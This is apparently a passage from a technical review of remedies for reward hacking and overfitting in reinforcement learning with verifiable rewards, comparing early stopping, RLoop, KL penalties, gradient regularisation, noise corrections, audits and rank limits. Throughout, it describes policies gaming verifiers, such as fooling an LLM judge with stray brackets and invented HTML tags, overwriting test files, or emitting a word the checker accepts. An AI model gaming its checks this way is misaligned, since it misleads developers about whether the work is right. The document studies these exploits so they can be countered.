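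For the RLVR models, adding the leading component at its original size would distinguish the two explanations. If enlarging the component causes the damage, Qwen2.5-7B-R1 should score about 78 on SafetyBench. If the tail protects the model from the leading component, the score should stay well below the fully trained model's 77.4. Enlarging the full update by the same factor would show whether any change of that size does similar harm.

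## Remedies and what each one corrects

A policy that has memorised its training prompts needs a different remedy from one that has learned to exploit flaws in its verifier. Fresh prompts prevent memorisation, but an exploit that works on every prompt will also work on new ones. Making the verifier stricter removes the exploit, though the policy can still memorise. Most tests of remedies report only final accuracy, which can rise for several reasons, so readers often have to infer which problem a method corrects from how it works.

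### Stopping early and changing the prompts

The simplest defence against prompt overfitting is to set some training problems aside, test the policy on them during the run and keep the checkpoint with the best score. This requires a few hundred problems and some extra sampling. The best score is biased upwards, though. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest measured score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the final accuracy has to be measured on other problems.

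Zeng and colleagues describe a run that would have benefited greatly from early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO on about 17,000 problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving at about step 140 in one account and step 300 in another, and then declined. Around step 750, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. They count 750 steps as about 45 passes through the data, so accuracy stopped improving after about 8 to 18 passes.

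Early stopping does not prevent narrowing. In their main comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained for 600 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best AIME accuracy. That checkpoint's pass@32 was still below the starting model's on all three other benchmarks, including a fall from 76.0 to 70.2 per cent on MATH. A policy can lose rare solutions while its average accuracy is still rising. Stopping when pass@32 peaks would keep more of those solutions but give up some accuracy.

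Never repeating a prompt rules out prompt overfitting but takes a lot of data. A run of 750 steps at this batch size would need about 765,000 problems. If each problem can safely be used 25 times, as in the experiments of Tan, Geng and colleagues, about 31,000 would be enough. Twenty-five uses may be too many for other models, since held-out accuracy levelled off after five passes in the overtraining run of Chen and colleagues.

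Filtering out problems that the policy already solves counteracts narrowing, as Chen and colleagues showed with their gating method, but it also leaves fewer problems to train on. If a filter keeps a fifth of the problems and the run stays the same length, the policy trains on each remaining problem five times as often. Filtering a small dataset can therefore reduce narrowing but increase prompt overfitting.

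### Restarting from the policy's own successes

Zeng and colleagues propose RLoop, which alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the policy's own successful responses. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the current policy with reinforcement learning for 200 steps and store its responses.
2. Keep the accepted responses to hard problems, meaning those on which fewer than 10 per cent of responses succeeded.
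3. Go back to the weights from the start of the round and fine-tune them on these responses for one epoch.
4. Start the next round from the fine-tuned model.

The method discards the weights from reinforcement learning and keeps only the text. That text includes solutions from early in the round that later checkpoints could no longer produce. In ordinary training, the share of validation problems lost between two checkpoints often exceeded 10 per cent and reached 35 per cent.

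The table compares three rounds of RLoop with 600 steps of DAPO. The other benchmarks are MinervaMath, Omni-MATH and MATH-500.

| | Starting model | DAPO | RLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 6.0 | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Average of the other three, accuracy | 13.7 | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2024, pass@32 | 46.7 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Average of the other three, pass@32 | 47.9 | 43.3 | 49.9 |

The abstract reports relative gains of 9 per cent in accuracy and over 15 per cent in pass@32, which are 2.9 and 7.4 points over all four benchmarks. The AIME figures are biased upward because AIME was also used to choose the checkpoints. On the other three benchmarks, RLoop added 1.6 points of accuracy and 6.6 points of pass@32, so it mainly corrects narrowing. The evidence comes from only one model, which can recite parts of MATH-500.

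RLoop may also reduce prompt overfitting. Its accuracy reached a new high in each round, while accuracy under ordinary training declined after step 300. Returning to earlier weights discards anything memorised since, but fine-tuning then teaches the policy the answers to the hard problems again. Zeng and colleagues did not compare rewards on training and held-out problems, so the size of this effect is unknown.

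The RLoop paper describes the extra computation as negligible. But selecting hard problems also raises the share of wrong answers among those the verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, about 2 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. On a problem that it solves 2 per cent of the time, about half of them are. RLoop would fine-tune on the second kind of problem and skip the first. This matters little with a strict answer checker, but it could matter a lot with unit tests or a language model as the judge.

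### KL penalties

A KL penalty is the standard defence against exploitation. But as shown earlier, the optimal policy under the penalty has the same ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted as the starting model, whatever the strength β. In the example where the verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, raising β from 0.04 to 0.3 only lowers accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent.

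In practice, training can drift away from those proportions, and the penalty opposes the drift whether it is harmful or helpful. Li and colleagues found a helpful drift in their small multiplication model when each false answer was acceptable on only one prompt. Because the prompts shared weights, rejection of that answer on the other prompts made it less probable everywhere. Without a penalty, accuracy reached 0.978. With β = 0.3, the policy kept the starting model's share of accepted wrong answers, and accuracy was 0.821.

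When the policy is exploiting its verifier, the penalty can prevent a severe failure. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with either a rule-based reward or scores from a small language model that was given the correct answer. The table shows test accuracy, with their own method, described below, in the last column.

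| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended up almost unable to solve the problems. The penalty prevented most of that damage. The rule-based reward left little to exploit, and there the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points.

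### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that exploits are often fragile. A particular arrangement of brackets may fool a judge while a slightly different one does not. If so, the reward has a sharp peak at the exploit and a flatter one at honest solutions. Their method therefore penalises steepness instead of distance from the starting model. If J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength, training maximises

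$$J(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

For a peak of the form J = 1 − kd²/2, where d is the distance from the top and k is the sharpness, the penalty is γk²d²/2. A peak ten times as sharp has a penalty a hundred times as large at the same distance. At the top both penalties are zero, so the method favours flat peaks only because training keeps moving around near the top.

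The algorithm computes the gradient g, takes a small trial step of size ε along it and computes a second gradient g′ from the same responses. It then returns to the original weights and updates them along g − γ(g′ − g)/ε. On eight GPUs, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Since generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, the whole step took about 1 per cent longer. Users also have to tune γ and ε.

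The results with the language-model judge support the idea, and the gradient norm rose as the exploitation began. The theory is weaker because the proof assumes continuous responses and a true reward that changes gradually between similar ones, whereas changing one digit of an answer can make it wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also say that the method could favour an exploit with a flat peak. For example, overwriting a test file works whatever else the response contains, so the penalty may do little to discourage it.

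Gradient regularisation did not help in a small simulated task reported in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). Like ordinary training, it increased the probability of wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

One experiment by Ackermann and colleagues comes close to testing for overfitting. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with a rule-based reward and grouped the test questions by the starting model's accuracy on them.

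| Starting accuracy of the group | No penalty, step 250 | No penalty, step 1,000 | Regularised, step 250 | Regularised, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 39.0 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 76.2 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Above 80% | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 |

Without the penalty, accuracy fell in every group except the easiest. Ackermann and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the reward was rule-based, so wrong verdicts are an unlikely cause. Prompt overfitting is a more plausible explanation, though confirming it would require the corresponding rewards on the training problems.

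Early stopping would have achieved part of the same benefit. The unregularised run's simple average over the five groups peaked at 55.1 at step 500 and fell to 54.0 by the end. The regularised run ended at 56.5, about 1.3 points above the best unregularised checkpoint. There appears to have been only one run of each kind.

Ackermann and colleagues report a related effect from updating the KL penalty's reference model at regular intervals. In a summarisation task with a learned reward model, the gradient became smaller late in each interval and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained this way won 78.1 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.2 per cent with a fixed reference model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the corresponding win rates were almost equal, at 82.0 and 82.5 per cent.

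### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier errs at random and its error rates are known, one can adjust the reward so that it is right on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use the formula

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

where r̃ is the observed reward, ρ⁺ the false-acceptance rate and ρ⁻ the false-rejection rate. The verifier in the running example has ρ⁺ = 0.10 and ρ⁻ = 0.05, so the denominator is 0.85. An accepted response gets 0.90/0.85 = 1.059 and a rejected one gets −0.10/0.85 = −0.118. The averages then come out as they should:

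- A right answer gets 0.95 × 1.059 − 0.05 × 0.118 = 1.
- A wrong answer gets 0.10 × 1.059 − 0.90 × 0.118 = 0.

This correction has no effect under standard GRPO because it shifts and scales all the rewards in a group equally, and the normalisation undoes both changes. With 2 accepted responses out of 8, the advantages are +1.73 for accepted responses and −0.58 for rejected ones, with or without the correction.

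Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction's scaling of the reward remains and multiplies every advantage by 1/0.85, or about 1.18. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same error rates for all prompts, so this factor is constant. Multiplying the reward's part of the update by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c and dividing the KL penalty by c. The correction therefore does not make the reward any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

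The results of El Mansouri and colleagues fit this interpretation. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K and added artificial errors to the rewards, with a false-acceptance rate of 10 per cent and a false-rejection rate of 20 per cent. The correction raised accuracy from 59.8 to 71.0 per cent, but training without any errors reached only 65.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the original learning rate was too low or the KL penalty too strong, in which case tuning them would help as much as the correction.

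With real reward models as verifiers, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 in programming. The largest gain, from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent, came with AceMath-7B-RM, whose error rates give a constant of 1.7. Clipping was left out of these runs, and Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected score under noise by about 6 points.

For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation in the normalisation with an estimate of what it would be without verifier errors. This correction is right on average, but it changes the relative weight of prompts and gives the most weight to the least reliable verdicts. In the running example, the advantage of an accepted response rises from 1.00 to 1.08 in an evenly split group, and from 2.65 to 4.60 in a group with one accepted response out of eight. A verifier that accepts 10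 per cent of wrong answers will often produce one acceptance in eight by mistake. If the policy's success rate matches the estimate for this group, about 3 per cent, the accepted answer is wrong 78 per cent of the time.

One version in the GRPO experiments applies the reward formula but keeps the ordinary normalisation, which makes it mathematically the same as no correction. Comparing it with the uncorrected version therefore gives an accidental measure of how much results vary by chance. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Qwen3-0.6B.

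| Reward model | No correction | Formula only | Formula and new normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop from 76.5 to 72.8 as evidence that the formula needs the new normalisation. The two methods are equivalent, so the 3.7-point drop more likely shows how much results vary between runs. The full correction's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are smaller than that drop.

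Estimating the verifier's error rates took 20 per cent of the training set, about 1,500 problems with known answers. Half of the problems had correct solutions and half had solutions with deliberately altered numbers. The verifier may detect these alterations more or less reliably than the policy's own mistakes, and its error rate can change as the policy improves.

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar correction and a second one that needs only the false-rejection rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, that rate can be estimated during training by sending about 10 per cent of rejected answers to a small second verifier. Correcting for false rejections raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker wrongly rejected answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gain over a plain rule-based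 reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Random errors may not need much correction. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, examines when errors slow learning and when they reverse it. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy learns at a speed proportional to 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ as long as this is positive, and gets worse if it is negative. In the example, learning would be 15 per cent slower. With a KL penalty or a fixed training budget, slower learning can lead to a lower final score.

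These corrections don't handle errors that the policy can cause. If the verifier always accepts answers containing a certain word, a wrong answer with that word gets a reward of 1.059, the same as an accepted right answer. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against such an exploit. They also note that the second correction failed on false labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

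### Adding penalties to the reward

When developers know what an exploit looks like, they can penalise it directly. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions, where models skipped the reasoning or put it in the wrong place. Their reward is

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{leak}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{format}}$$

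The first term is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a wrong one in the wrong format. The leak penalty applies if the reasoning section is too similar to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The format penalty applies if too many words come before the reasoning section.

The experiment used two 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1,000 questions and tested on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another. The table compares models trained with and without the penalties.

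| Model and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same source | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other source | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen, same source | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other source | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |

Qwen improved on both tests, while Llama became worse on questions from the other source. With 200 questions, differences of a few points could be chance. Tarek and Beheshti also counted violations with the same rules that the penalties use, so a policy that leaked the answer in wording those rules don't cover would avoid the penalty and the evaluation would miss the violation. Human judges preferred the trained Llama model's responses, but they compared it with the model before any fine-tuning, which doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

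A model can also learn to satisfy an easy extra reward term at the expense of the main task. In their rule-based experiments, Ackermann and colleagues rewarded both correctness and format. Without regularisation, the smaller model optimised mainly for format and solved fewer problems, even though neither term could be exploited on its own.

### Information from outside the verifier

Corrections, KL penalties and gradient regularisation all work with the verdicts the verifier has already given. Moya and colleagues prove that no method limited to this information can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without risking a loss of right ones. Suppose a verifier accepts both 12 and 15 as answers to a problem. The training record is the same whichever is right. An update that shifts probability from 15 to 12 improves the model if 12 is right but makes it worse if 15 is. More training data from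 the same verifier can't show which answer is right.

The proof shows that success cannot be guaranteed, but a remedy can still work in a particular case. Gradient regularisation worked against exploits of the language-model judge because the exploits in that task happened to be fragile, which cannot be established from the verdicts.

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to audit some accepted responses, which means finding out whether they are really correct. Training then adds a correction that makes the audited wrong answers less probable. A plain correction of this kind could also suppress similar right answers, so they first remove the part of it that lies along the reward gradient:

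$$u = -\lambda\left(I - \frac{g\,g^{\top}}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here g is the gradient of the acceptance rate, p_wrong is the probability of the audited wrong answers, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength. Because u is perpendicular to g, a small step along u leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so any probability that the correction takes from wrong accepted answers must go to right ones. This assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer and that the audits cover the wrong answers well enough.

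A test of the method used Qwen2-0.5B and a task that required replacing a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and the rest wrong. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of responses, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2 per cent, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2 per cent.

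The result with partial audits is more useful, because anyone who audits every accepted response knows the true reward and could train on that instead. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses would still take 16,000 audits in a run where half of 128,000 rollouts are accepted. The test also made exploitation unusually easy to correct, since there was only one exploit and the model had seen correct solutions in fine-tuning.

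Other uses of trusted verdicts have had more mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that switched to a faultless verifier at intervals. Using it every tenth step let a stalled policy recover slowly, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the exploit. Improving the verifier often adds less overhead. Having a small model recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejected added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per step by 6 per cent, but this corrects false rejections and does not address exploitation.

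Hardening a judge against known exploits addresses exploitation. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers fine-tuned a judge on strings that had fooled it. Its false acceptances during training fell from an average of 655 to 42 per run, and all the collapses they had caused disappeared. A new search then found other strings that fooled the hardened judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

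When developers cannot repair every error, which ones they repair matters more than how many. Li and colleagues gave their model two kinds of false answer, one that the verifier accepted on every prompt and others that it accepted on only one prompt each. They then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared answer gave an accuracy of 0.987, and removing the single-prompt answers gave 0.909. With a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so developers could not have used it to tell which repair was better.

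### Remedies in weight space

If the smaller components of a weight update cause overfitting, limiting or removing them should reduce it. Researchers have limited or removed these components before, during and after training, but mostly to save computation.

| Method | What it saves | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training a rank-1 adapter | Memory for trained parameters | About the same as full training when the learning rate suits |
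| Keeping only the leading component of a finished run | Nothing, since it needs the whole run | About 99 per cent of full accuracy in mathematics, with losses elsewhere |
| Extrapolating an early direction (RELEX) | 80 to 85 per cent of the training steps | Within about 2 points of full training |
| Periodic rank-1 substitution | Nothing | Slightly lower test accuracy, much lower training reward |

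None of these results shows that the method reduced overfitting. Evidence for that would be a smaller performance gap between training and held-out problems under the same sampling settings, or higher held-out accuracy than full training with early stopping. A score that only matches full training shows that the discarded part of the update was unnecessary for the test, but that part may also have been harmless.

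Periodic substitution comes closest to a direct attempt at a remedy. Training reward fell, but the resets may have caused the drop, and a lower training reward has no value in itself. Ye and colleagues reject the procedure as a training method. It also adds computation, because every weight matrix must be decomposed every ten steps.

The generalisation bound described earlier implies that the very smallest adapters can't memorise their training problems, but the bound depends on how many bits an adapter stores, not on its rank.

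### Why a rank limit does not stop exploitation

Even that bound only compares the verifier's reward on training problems with its reward on new ones. A policy that exploits the verifier equally well on both satisfies the bound. Limiting the policy's capacity can prevent it from memorizing answers to individual problems, but not from learning an exploit that works on every problem, because such an exploit takes almost no capacity to store.

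Such an exploit can also fit in a single direction. Suppose the inputs to a model's last layer all have the same component along some direction v, so that v·x = 1 for every input x. The rank-1 update

$$\Delta W = c\,u\,v^{\top}$$

then adds the same vector, c·u, to the output on every prompt. If this raises the score of one token by 10 and leaves the others alone, a token with a probability of 0.001 rises to 0.96. In the arithmetic experiment where a single word secured acceptance, an update of this kind would be enough to produce the word almost every time. The rank-1 adapters that exploited the step rewards of Gernitis confirm that this can happen in practice.

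A rank limit might favour exploits over correct solutions. In their multiplication model, Li and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between gradients for different prompts was 0.03 for correct answers and 0.29 for a false answer that the verifier accepted on every prompt. Learning the correct answers therefore required a nearly independent weight change for each prompt. When only a few directions are available, a behaviour that uses the same direction on all prompts has an advantage over one that needs many. Correct reasoning in a large model may share more between prompts than memorised multiplication does, so this advantage could be smaller or absent there. A tight enough limit could make exploits harder to learn if they differ from prompt to prompt.
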